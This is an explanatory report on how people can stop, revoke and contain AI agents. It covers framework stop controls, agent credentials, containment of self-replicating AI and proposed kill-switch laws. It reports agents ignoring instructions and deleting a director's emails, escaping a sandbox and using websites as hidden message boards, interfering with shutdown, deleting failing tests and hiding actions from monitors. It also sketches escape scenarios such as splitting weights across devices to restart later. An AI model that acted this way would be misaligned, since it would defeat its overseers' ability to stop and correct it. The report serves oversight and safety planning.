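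Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had trouble stopping an OpenClaw agent on her own computer. She had used it for weeks on a test inbox before connecting it to her larger, real one. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

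Yue wrote on X that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she attributed the deletions to context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can still read it. She said the agent had lost her instruction in the process. This would fit the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox, since a larger inbox gives the software more text to shorten.

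It is less clear why the commands from her phone failed. A stop request sent by chat is more input for the model, which may not process it until the current step is over, or may not follow it. Ending the process works regardless of the model's output. Yue could do this because she was close enough to run to the computer. Someone whose agent ran on a rented server would have needed its login details, and perhaps a laptop to connect from.

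Developers can also be slow to stop their own agents. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox meant to isolate it and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

### Stop commands that leave work running

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they reviewed. They found none for four others, which also act without supervision. Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once, so a company with 50 agents would have to either leave a faulty one running or stop all 50.

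*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether such controls work in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used small programs without an AI model and recorded when each action took effect. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. For example, cancelling a run did not interrupt a tool that was already sending a payment on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest).

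Usually only the action already in progress still goes through after the model is cut off. That matters little for a web search but a great deal for a bank transfer.

Khan found a more serious fault in approval gates, which pause an agent until a person agrees to an action. Five of the six frameworks have them, and in all five, if the model asked for two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other could run during the pause. When Khan connected real models to the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had written the tasks to make such requests possible. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

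Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. When someone cancels the run, the program blocks all later actions. It adds about a millisecond to each action that changes something. It works only if the agent has no other route out, so an overlooked password or an unmonitored network connection would defeat it. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the control outside the agent.

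An agent is harder to stop when its work has spread to other companies. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's owner sees that the system has accepted the cancellation, the agent's process has ended, and the identity provider has revoked its token. These signs are accurate, but none of them covers a message the agent had already put in another company's queue. A program there later picks up the message and completes the order.

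Zhu and Wang propose that the owner withdraw the authority behind the whole task. Every service involved would then put up a barrier against new actions under that authority and account for the work it had already accepted. The owner would learn that the task can no longer act, that it can still act, or that its status is unknown. A service that doesn't respond counts as unknown, however long the owner waits. In their tests, a scheduled action went through after cancellation alone, but the barrier blocked it. The tests used simulated services, and the method still depends on real companies agreeing to install the barriers.

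Agents that have started other agents raise a similar problem. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking delegated authority, shows that a simple cutoff can stop too little or too much. Suppose a firm's agent hires another company's translation agent, which also works for a hospital. If the firm withdraws authority only on its own systems, the translation agent may keep working for the firm. If the firm's order shuts the translation agent down, the hospital loses it too. To stop only the firm's translations, the services involved need to track who authorised each piece of work.

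### Reversing what the agent has done

Some of a stopped agent's actions are easier to reverse than others. A shop can cancel a payment that has been authorised but not yet collected, but a collected payment needs a refund, which the shop may refuse. A sender can correct a wrong email with a second one, but the recipient may already have acted on the first one. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code in minutes, but that does not recover data the faulty version deleted.

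Wiping the server right away stops the travel agent, but it may also destroy the only record of which tickets the agent bought, making the repair harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends isolating the affected material and recording where it came from before deleting anything. The firm could disconnect the server from the network, copy its logs and compare them with the travel site's orders.

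Restarting an agent can also repeat actions it has already taken. Khan found that the LangGraph framework ran a step again from the beginning when a person approved the agent's request to continue. If the agent had made a payment earlier in that step, it paid twice. To avoid this, OpenClaw instructs the model after an interruption to check what it had already done.

Few developers clearly explain how to reverse an agent's work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found recovery or rollback clearly described in only two and partly described in 38. Some systems may have controls their makers have not published, but a customer choosing an agent would not know about them.

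### Telling sites which agent they are dealing with

The travel site in the example could block the agent in minutes, but only if it could tell which customer was an agent. Several proposals would give agents identifiers that sites could check. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published stable browser names and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A site can check these signatures against a key that OpenAI publishes, and other programs cannot easily forge them.

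A signature like this identifies the product but not necessarily the particular agent. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards for online identity have often blurred the two. If a site can identify only the product, it has to block all of that product's users to stop one faulty agent. Giving each running agent its own identifier lets the site block just that agent, but the site then needs a rule for any other agents it starts.

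A registry would list agents and their operators, so that a site with a complaint could find out whom to contact. In the simplest version, the operator publishes a file on its own website listing the agent's name, address and abilities. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares this with four other designs, including a Microsoft directory for companies that manage their own agents and a distributed index with signed records. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. A registry might have helped if the agents had presented their correct identifiers, but agents breaking into servers were very unlikely to do so.

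Revocable credentials would give a site a stronger reason to check, because an agent without a valid one could not log in. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. If the owner or issuer withdraws the credential, every site that checks it should refuse the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would also cancel every credential derived from the original, so that the withdrawal covers any agents the first one has started. Purchases made after the withdrawal would not be legally authorised, even if a website that was slow to act on it accepted them.

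Withdrawing a credential may not keep an agent out permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between ending an agent's current session and removing its identity and all its permissions. If the firm only ends the session, the travel site may still list the agent as a trusted user, and anyone who obtains a new token for it can restore its access.

### Privacy, evasion and central control

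Flanagan's main worry is privacy. If several sites see the same identifier, they can combine what they know about the agent's user. An agent's requests may also reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A site needs to know that the agent may buy the ticket, but not all of those details. An issuer could give the agent a different identifier for each site, though the issuer might still be able to connect them.

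Evasion is easier to document. Six of the 30 agents in the index presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Sites could require every visitor to prove they are a person or a registered agent, but then people who have never used an agent would also have to identify themselves.

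Central control makes revocation simpler but also more dangerous. If every site trusted one issuer, that company could stop an agent everywhere by withdrawing a single credential, and a government could order the company to cut off a person or business the government disliked. Having many issuers reduces that power, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that there is then no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. The usual answer is to make credentials expire quickly, which suits a five-minute task better than an agent meant to run for months.

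No widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists yet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. It suggests a standards body could use government money to set up an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on.

### How far adoption has got

Standards bodies were still working out the basics of identifying agents and controlling their access in 2026. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how organisations should identify agents and issue and revoke their keys. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October its staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity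 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). At its November meeting in San Francisco, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still debating how to identify agents.

Governments have the same problem with their own AI agents. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

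Companies can already buy some of the controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that manages what an agent may access while it runs and can add monitoring in separate hardware. Nvidia says the hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. That would help against an agent breaking out of a sandbox, but it would not have saved Yue's emails, because she had given the agent access to her inbox.

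Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that, because control of an agent is divided among so many companies, the law should require a working way to stop it at each point where someone could halt it. Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases involving harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority.

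## Copies that no one controls

A server's owner, or the company that rents it out, can shut it down once they know what it is running. That is little help if a model has copied itself onto machines whose owners have not noticed or refuse to cooperate. Responders then have to find and isolate those machines, and remove any surviving copies before restoring the services they cut off.

### How much of this has happened

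No outbreak of this kind appears to have happened yet, though parts of one have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts both as things AI agents have already done. Full escape, in which a model keeps running outside its developer's control, was still hypothetical in October, though Sourbut thinks it may be near.

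Outside researchers later traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the agents used such sites as hidden message boards. The sites stored the agents' messages but did not run the model. The agents depended on copies of the model that OpenAI hosted, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests.

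Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major escapes from test environments by early September. It objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important questions. The objection is useful here because an agent that leaves its sandbox while its developer can still shut it down is a much smaller problem than a copy nobody can find.

Machines already run malicious AI software without their owners' consent. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Somebody presumably collects the money, so there is probably a person the police could arrest. *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (Wired, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests, models have also hacked into other computers and copied themselves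 there when prompted to.

Anthropic has warned that self-replicating AI is coming soon. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Self-copying software has existed since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet further than its author had expected. Unlike the worm, a capable model could change its methods when defenders responded, but it would also need far more hardware.

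### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into two kinds, accidental and adversarial. Accidental loss comes from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For example, thousands of trading agents might drain a market of cash faster than anyone can intervene, even though none is resisting its operators. In adversarial loss, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

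Circuit breakers suit accidents, because the trouble usually ends once the systems are disconnected, and operators can then reset the breakers quickly. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. Every measure would stay in force until investigators verify that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much disruption it is worth accepting to contain them.

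| Class | Scale of the response | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval of actions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Parts of critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of a national network into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, action with other countries |
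| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

OpenAI's response in July would fall in Class 0, since the company could stop its agents without outside help. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. If closing one data centre is not enough, copies have probably spread to many places, so closing two or three is unlikely to be enough either.

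Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve them for an imminent threat to human control, and would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He doubts officials could get such evidence quickly. An automatic trigger would be faster, but a false alarm would be catastrophic.

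Responders may find it hard to tell an accident from an adversary during an incident. The cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July resembles the unplanned coordination that Gruetzemacher calls accidental, but their search for new routes to the internet looks more adversarial. If responders treat an accident as an adversary, they keep services offline longer than necessary. The opposite mistake is usually worse, because a quick reset gives an adversarial system another chance.

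### Finding the machines and isolating them

Barnett and colleagues write in an appendix that the first task in an emergency shutdown is to find the hardware, for instance by tracing an AI system's network address. In their optimistic case, the copies are in a few data centres that authorities can easily locate and shut down. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or across a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and tools that recognise AI-written text might help to find these copies, but Barnett and colleagues think the search could be effectively impossible.

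A network address may lead only to another hijacked machine that relays the traffic. More generally, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Suppose a copy is running on a university laboratory server that nobody uses in August. The university's network staff could disconnect the server within minutes and keep its disk for investigators. But they would have no reason to check it unless they noticed unusual traffic or somebody complained. If the server's owner knew about the copy and wanted to keep it, responders would need a court or the police, and perhaps the help of a foreign government.

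When responders can't identify the individual machines running a model, they can cut off something that many machines share. They might close a suspect cloud region, or disconnect part of a network so that copies inside it can't reach machines elsewhere. Cutting an area's electricity stops every machine there that has no battery or generator, but it also stops traffic lights and water pumps. Each measure reaches more unknown copies than isolating one server, but also harms more uninvolved people.

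Copies on personal computers may be impossible to shut down. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into stopping them by cutting off parts of the electrical grid or by using electromagnetic weapons or pervasive cyberweapons, but do not claim that these methods would work.

It is therefore much better to act early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period, just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues list ways to lengthen that period. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work sites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent servers, move money or hire help. Companies could repair security weaknesses in advance, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with such a system.

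### How quickly survivors could recover

A nearly complete shutdown may buy less time than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and responders stop 99 per cent of them in one night, leaving 100. If the survivors double every two days, the time to get back to 10,000 is:

2 days × log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) = 2 × 6.64 = 13.3 days

| Share stopped | Copies left | Time to return to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
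| 90% | 1,000 | 6.6 days |
| 99% | 100 | 13.3 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 19.9 days |
| 99.99% | 1 | 26.6 days |

If a tenth as many copies survive, recovery takes only 6.6 days longer. Even one surviving copy would restore the total in less than four weeks.

The calculation assumes that every survivor can copy itself, that there is always free hardware, and that nobody removes any more copies after the first night. Responders can break the last assumption by continuing to search. Doubling every two days means growing by about 41 per cent a day, so the total shrinks if they remove 30 per cent of the copies each day:

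1.41 × 0.70 = 0.99

At 40 per cent a day, the 100 survivors would fall to one in about four weeks. That may be too optimistic, because responders are likely to find the easiest copies first, and the last few could take much longer.

### Where would the copies find chips?

The assumption of free hardware is the easiest to challenge. If each copy needs a server with eight AI chips, 10,000 copies need 80,000 chips. The final doubling, from 5,000 copies to 10,000, needs 40,000 more chips in two days. These chips are expensive, and most owners keep them busy. A company would probably investigate if its own jobs suddenly slowed down.

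The chips are also traceable. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres periodically. Chips that report their own location would be more convenient, but no working prototypes existed in 2025. With a good register of chips, responders would know where to look, though not which model a server was running.

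An escaped AI might have to find computing power on many different devices and overcome their defences, while the people fighting it could use whole data centres, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND.

Scarce hardware makes the 13-day recovery unlikely for a large, capable model, but a small number of copies could still survive. Fifty copies would need only 400 chips, which might be spread across dozens of organisations in many countries. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, which are far more common. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, which would be hard to eradicate because they would be widespread and could keep copying themselves.

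The danger from uncontrolled copies depends on how many it takes to do harm. An AI system that needed thousands of copies working together would have trouble hiding its hardware, but one that could do serious damage with ten copies could hide it easily.

### Removing survivors before service returns

Once responders have contained an outbreak, there will be strong pressure to turn everything back on before anyone has removed the surviving copies. Gruetzemacher notes that after an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever allowed the systems to coordinate. But an adversarial system could have prepared for the shutdown.

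In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's devices. It also leaves behind an ordinary program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be relaxing their controls, the program reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt written before the shutdown. The model might run extremely slowly across so many devices, but it could use what it had learned from its first attempt. To set this up, the system would need stolen credentials for many devices, and defenders might notice the theft.

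Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode so that staff can run diagnostics before restoring normal service. The surest method is to keep the containment measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to replace the equipment unless the damage has already come close to threatening human survival.

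### RAND's three extreme options

Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide, if an escaped AI threatened people on a large scale or the survival of the US government. The analysis excluded more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. None of the three options Vermeer assessed looked reliable.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take:

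15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. It is also unclear how much damage they would do. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the electromagnetic pulse inside it tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse would probably do more harm to the power grid, which people would need in order to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

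#### Global internet shutdown

The United States could try to shut down the internet by attacking the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's top-level servers, called root servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without using the domain name system.

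Another approach is to make the large backbone networks withdraw the routes that carry traffic between them, which could make nearly the entire internet unreachable. But the US government would have to control almost all of these networks at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. An AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

The internet is hard to disconnect physically because it has many spare connections. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, by one count, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some of it.

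All three methods would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but copies already on a machine would keep running. People would have to hunt for them without the internet, while banks, emergency services and much else were failing.

#### Specialised counter-AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the escaped AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the copies and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's computers, so they would need some of the abilities that made the original AI dangerous.

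An AI built to hunt the escaped one might be too limited to win if people control it tightly, but it might escape too if they give it more freedom. A built-in kill switch would help people remove the digital vermin afterwards, but the escaped AI could also find and use it. Nobody has yet shown that these tools would work, but Vermeer still finds them more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, partly because defenders could give them much more computing power than the escaped AI would have.

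Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly to remove surviving copies after containment, because the tools do not immediately cut off the power, chips or networks an AI depends on.

Some responses that Vermeer excluded might still work. Countries that had planned together could take many smaller actions at once, such as isolating their own networks and closing particular data centres, with much less damage. Vermeer excluded these because countries would have no time to negotiate them from scratch in a crisis.

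### Who would act, and on what evidence?

RAND had found little of this planning in place a few months earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reported that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. Developers' safety policies also set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Given the same warning signs, one company might call the government while another handled them as a routine support issue.

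Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition with detection criteria, along with clear escalation procedures and regular drills. They also want governments to track computing resources and to consider making developers report incidents. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

RAND also ran a two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, to test how officials might respond (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

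In the first half, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their aims were unknown.

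The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If uncontrolled AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly threaten China and seek its help at the same time. OpenAI took about nine days to link the real break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, slightly longer than the players had to wait.

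Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could. They did not know which equipment was most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that had built and installed it.

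Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise. This is weak evidence about a real outbreak, because the script had already spread the agents around the world. The exercise is more informative about what officials would lack. Players in one run noted that they could not trust their phones and computers if the agents had compromised the telecommunications network, so they would need a separate, secure way to communicate. All four groups wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance.

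Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted citizens to destroy devices that might be dangerous, which could remove machines the authorities had no other way to reach. Others feared that people would destroy equipment the response needed.

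## Bills that would require a shutdown capability

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an AI company to be able to switch off its own models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because it had built its service to allow this, and OpenAI is voluntarily making its own switch faster. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a working switch, but the governor vetoed it. Two members of Congress proposed a federal version, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026. Three broader federal bills would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

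The California bill would have required companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, but it would not have given officials emergency power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require that ability and also give officials that power.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training such a model.

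Under SB 1047, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of the model, the model itself, and all its derivatives, which included plain copies, retrained versions and copies combined with other software. This goes further than most withdrawals. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public but apparently kept it running for tests, which a full shutdown would also have ended.

The bill didn't define "promptly". It left each developer to write down its conditions for shutting down a model, and to publish that plan with any secrets removed. No official could order a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules and ask a court for an injunction.

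Developers also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a water company used the model to control its pumps, for instance, the developer might give the company's engineers an hour to switch to manual control before cutting off their access. The bill did not specify how much danger would justify skipping that hour.

The duty applied only to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", another phrase the bill did not define. A developer clearly controls the copies on its own servers, but it is less clear that Anthropic controls the copies of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, which run in accounts it cannot access. The bill also did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a developer could have remained unable to shut down a copy on a military network.

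### Open weights and the kill-switch objection

The limit to controlled copies was a concession. In the version that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody, control or possession. Open-source developers feared that they would be held responsible for other people's copies, which they could not stop.

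Wiener narrowed the duty during the spring and summer so that the bill no longer required a kill switch for downloaded copies. A developer could have released a model's weights and complied by being able to stop the copies it controlled, even if thousands of others kept running. In August 2024, after this change, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still wrote in Fortune that a kill switch would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might later shut down.

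Li's side had a better argument against another part of SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The rule also covered derivatives, so developers would have had to consider what others might do with the weights. That could have discouraged some releases even without the shutdown requirement.

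The final version also applied to anyone who retrained a downloaded covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. They would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed a shutdown switch for it. A university that spent $50,000 adapting the same model would not have needed one.

### A second switch in the data centre

SB 1047 required some hosts to have a switch as well. The duty fell on anyone who operated a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the threshold works out at:

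10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips

The operator would have had to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models. To do so, it would only have needed to know which machines the customer was renting, not which models were running on them.

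The duty would have worked best against a large developer that refused to stop its own model. It would have done little to stop a thief, who needs about eight chips to run a stolen copy and could rent them from a host far below the threshold. The penalties were also small. An operator without a working switch would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, while 50,000 H100s cost more than a billion dollars.

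### The veto and what replaced the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of where the model was used. His veto message did not single out the shutdown duty.

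A shutdown requirement that covers only models costing at least $100 million to train would miss a cheaper model that is very good at one dangerous task, so the first objection has some force. But the largest developers serve the most people, and they have servers they can shut down. A lower threshold would have added many small developers whose models are mostly run by other people.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the shutdown duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and must report such incidents to the state. A developer might include a shutdown in its framework, but the law does not require it to build or test one. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, does not require a shutdown capability either. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American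 Enterprise Institute, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may return to the idea of requiring a shutdown capability. On 7 December 2026, its lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would, among other things, ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

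### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress had not passed it by early December. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it.

A company has to meet three conditions before the bill applies to it:

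- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices, or operates a product that includes one.
- It makes that system available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test may not cover new models, depending on what "such technology" means. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means one particular model, the bill would not cover any new model until at least the January after its release, though unexpected faults are most likely before then. If it means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would qualify easily. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better. The Homeland Security Secretary could settle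 the question, because the bill requires the Secretary to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

A covered company would have to maintain four technical abilities.

| Required ability | What it might mean for a company with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | The model answers nobody, including the company's own staff |
| Terminate user access | Customers lose the model, but staff can still run it |
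| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | The company blocks one criminal's account, or every request that resembles a known attack |
| Shut down the technology | Undefined, but perhaps an end to training as well |

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures that match the size of the risk, such as throttling the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and it is much like the plan by O'Brien and colleagues. The rule requiring the switch is due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, while the Secretary has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch up to three months before they see the government's advice.

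#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
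- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill's definition of loss of control covers any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions, even if control would be easy to regain. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work appears finished might qualify, and so might GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a nationwide shutdown over a deleted test, but the Secretary would have broad discretion.

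The power is narrow in that the incident must already have happened. The bill mentions credible risk only in the part about milder measures that companies should be able to take, although Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If a laboratory showed that a public model could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody had yet tried, the Secretary probably could not order a halt.

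#### From order to appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. It would have to do so "as soon as practicable", with no limit in hours, though the Secretary could presumably set a deadline in the order.

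The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used all its time would have an answer within:

48 hours + 5 days = 7 days

The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. When Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June, Anthropic had no comparable timetable for an appeal. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that lost both appeals would depend on the Secretary to lift it.

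Breaking the bill's general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order up to $20 million a day. For some companies, that is less than they earn by keeping the model running:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

A company whose daily revenue from one model exceeds the maximum daily fine could pay the fine every day and still have revenue left. Few companies would find this sensible, because they would also have running costs and the attorney general could ask a court to force them to comply. The fine is a stronger threat to a company near the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day.

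A clause near the end may weaken the duty more than the size of the fines does. A violation that results from a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that finds a small fault during a routine check. But if a software bug made the switch fail during a real shutdown order, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix the bug.

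### How the bill would handle a hosted model

Suppose a hosted model conceals its actions from its developer's monitoring system, and the Secretary orders the developer to withdraw it. The developer blocks the model's name, tells its customers and reports that the withdrawal is complete. The Secretary must then verify the withdrawal through an audit, operating records, an inspection or a similar review. This would improve on the situation in June, when customers could check only their own requests.

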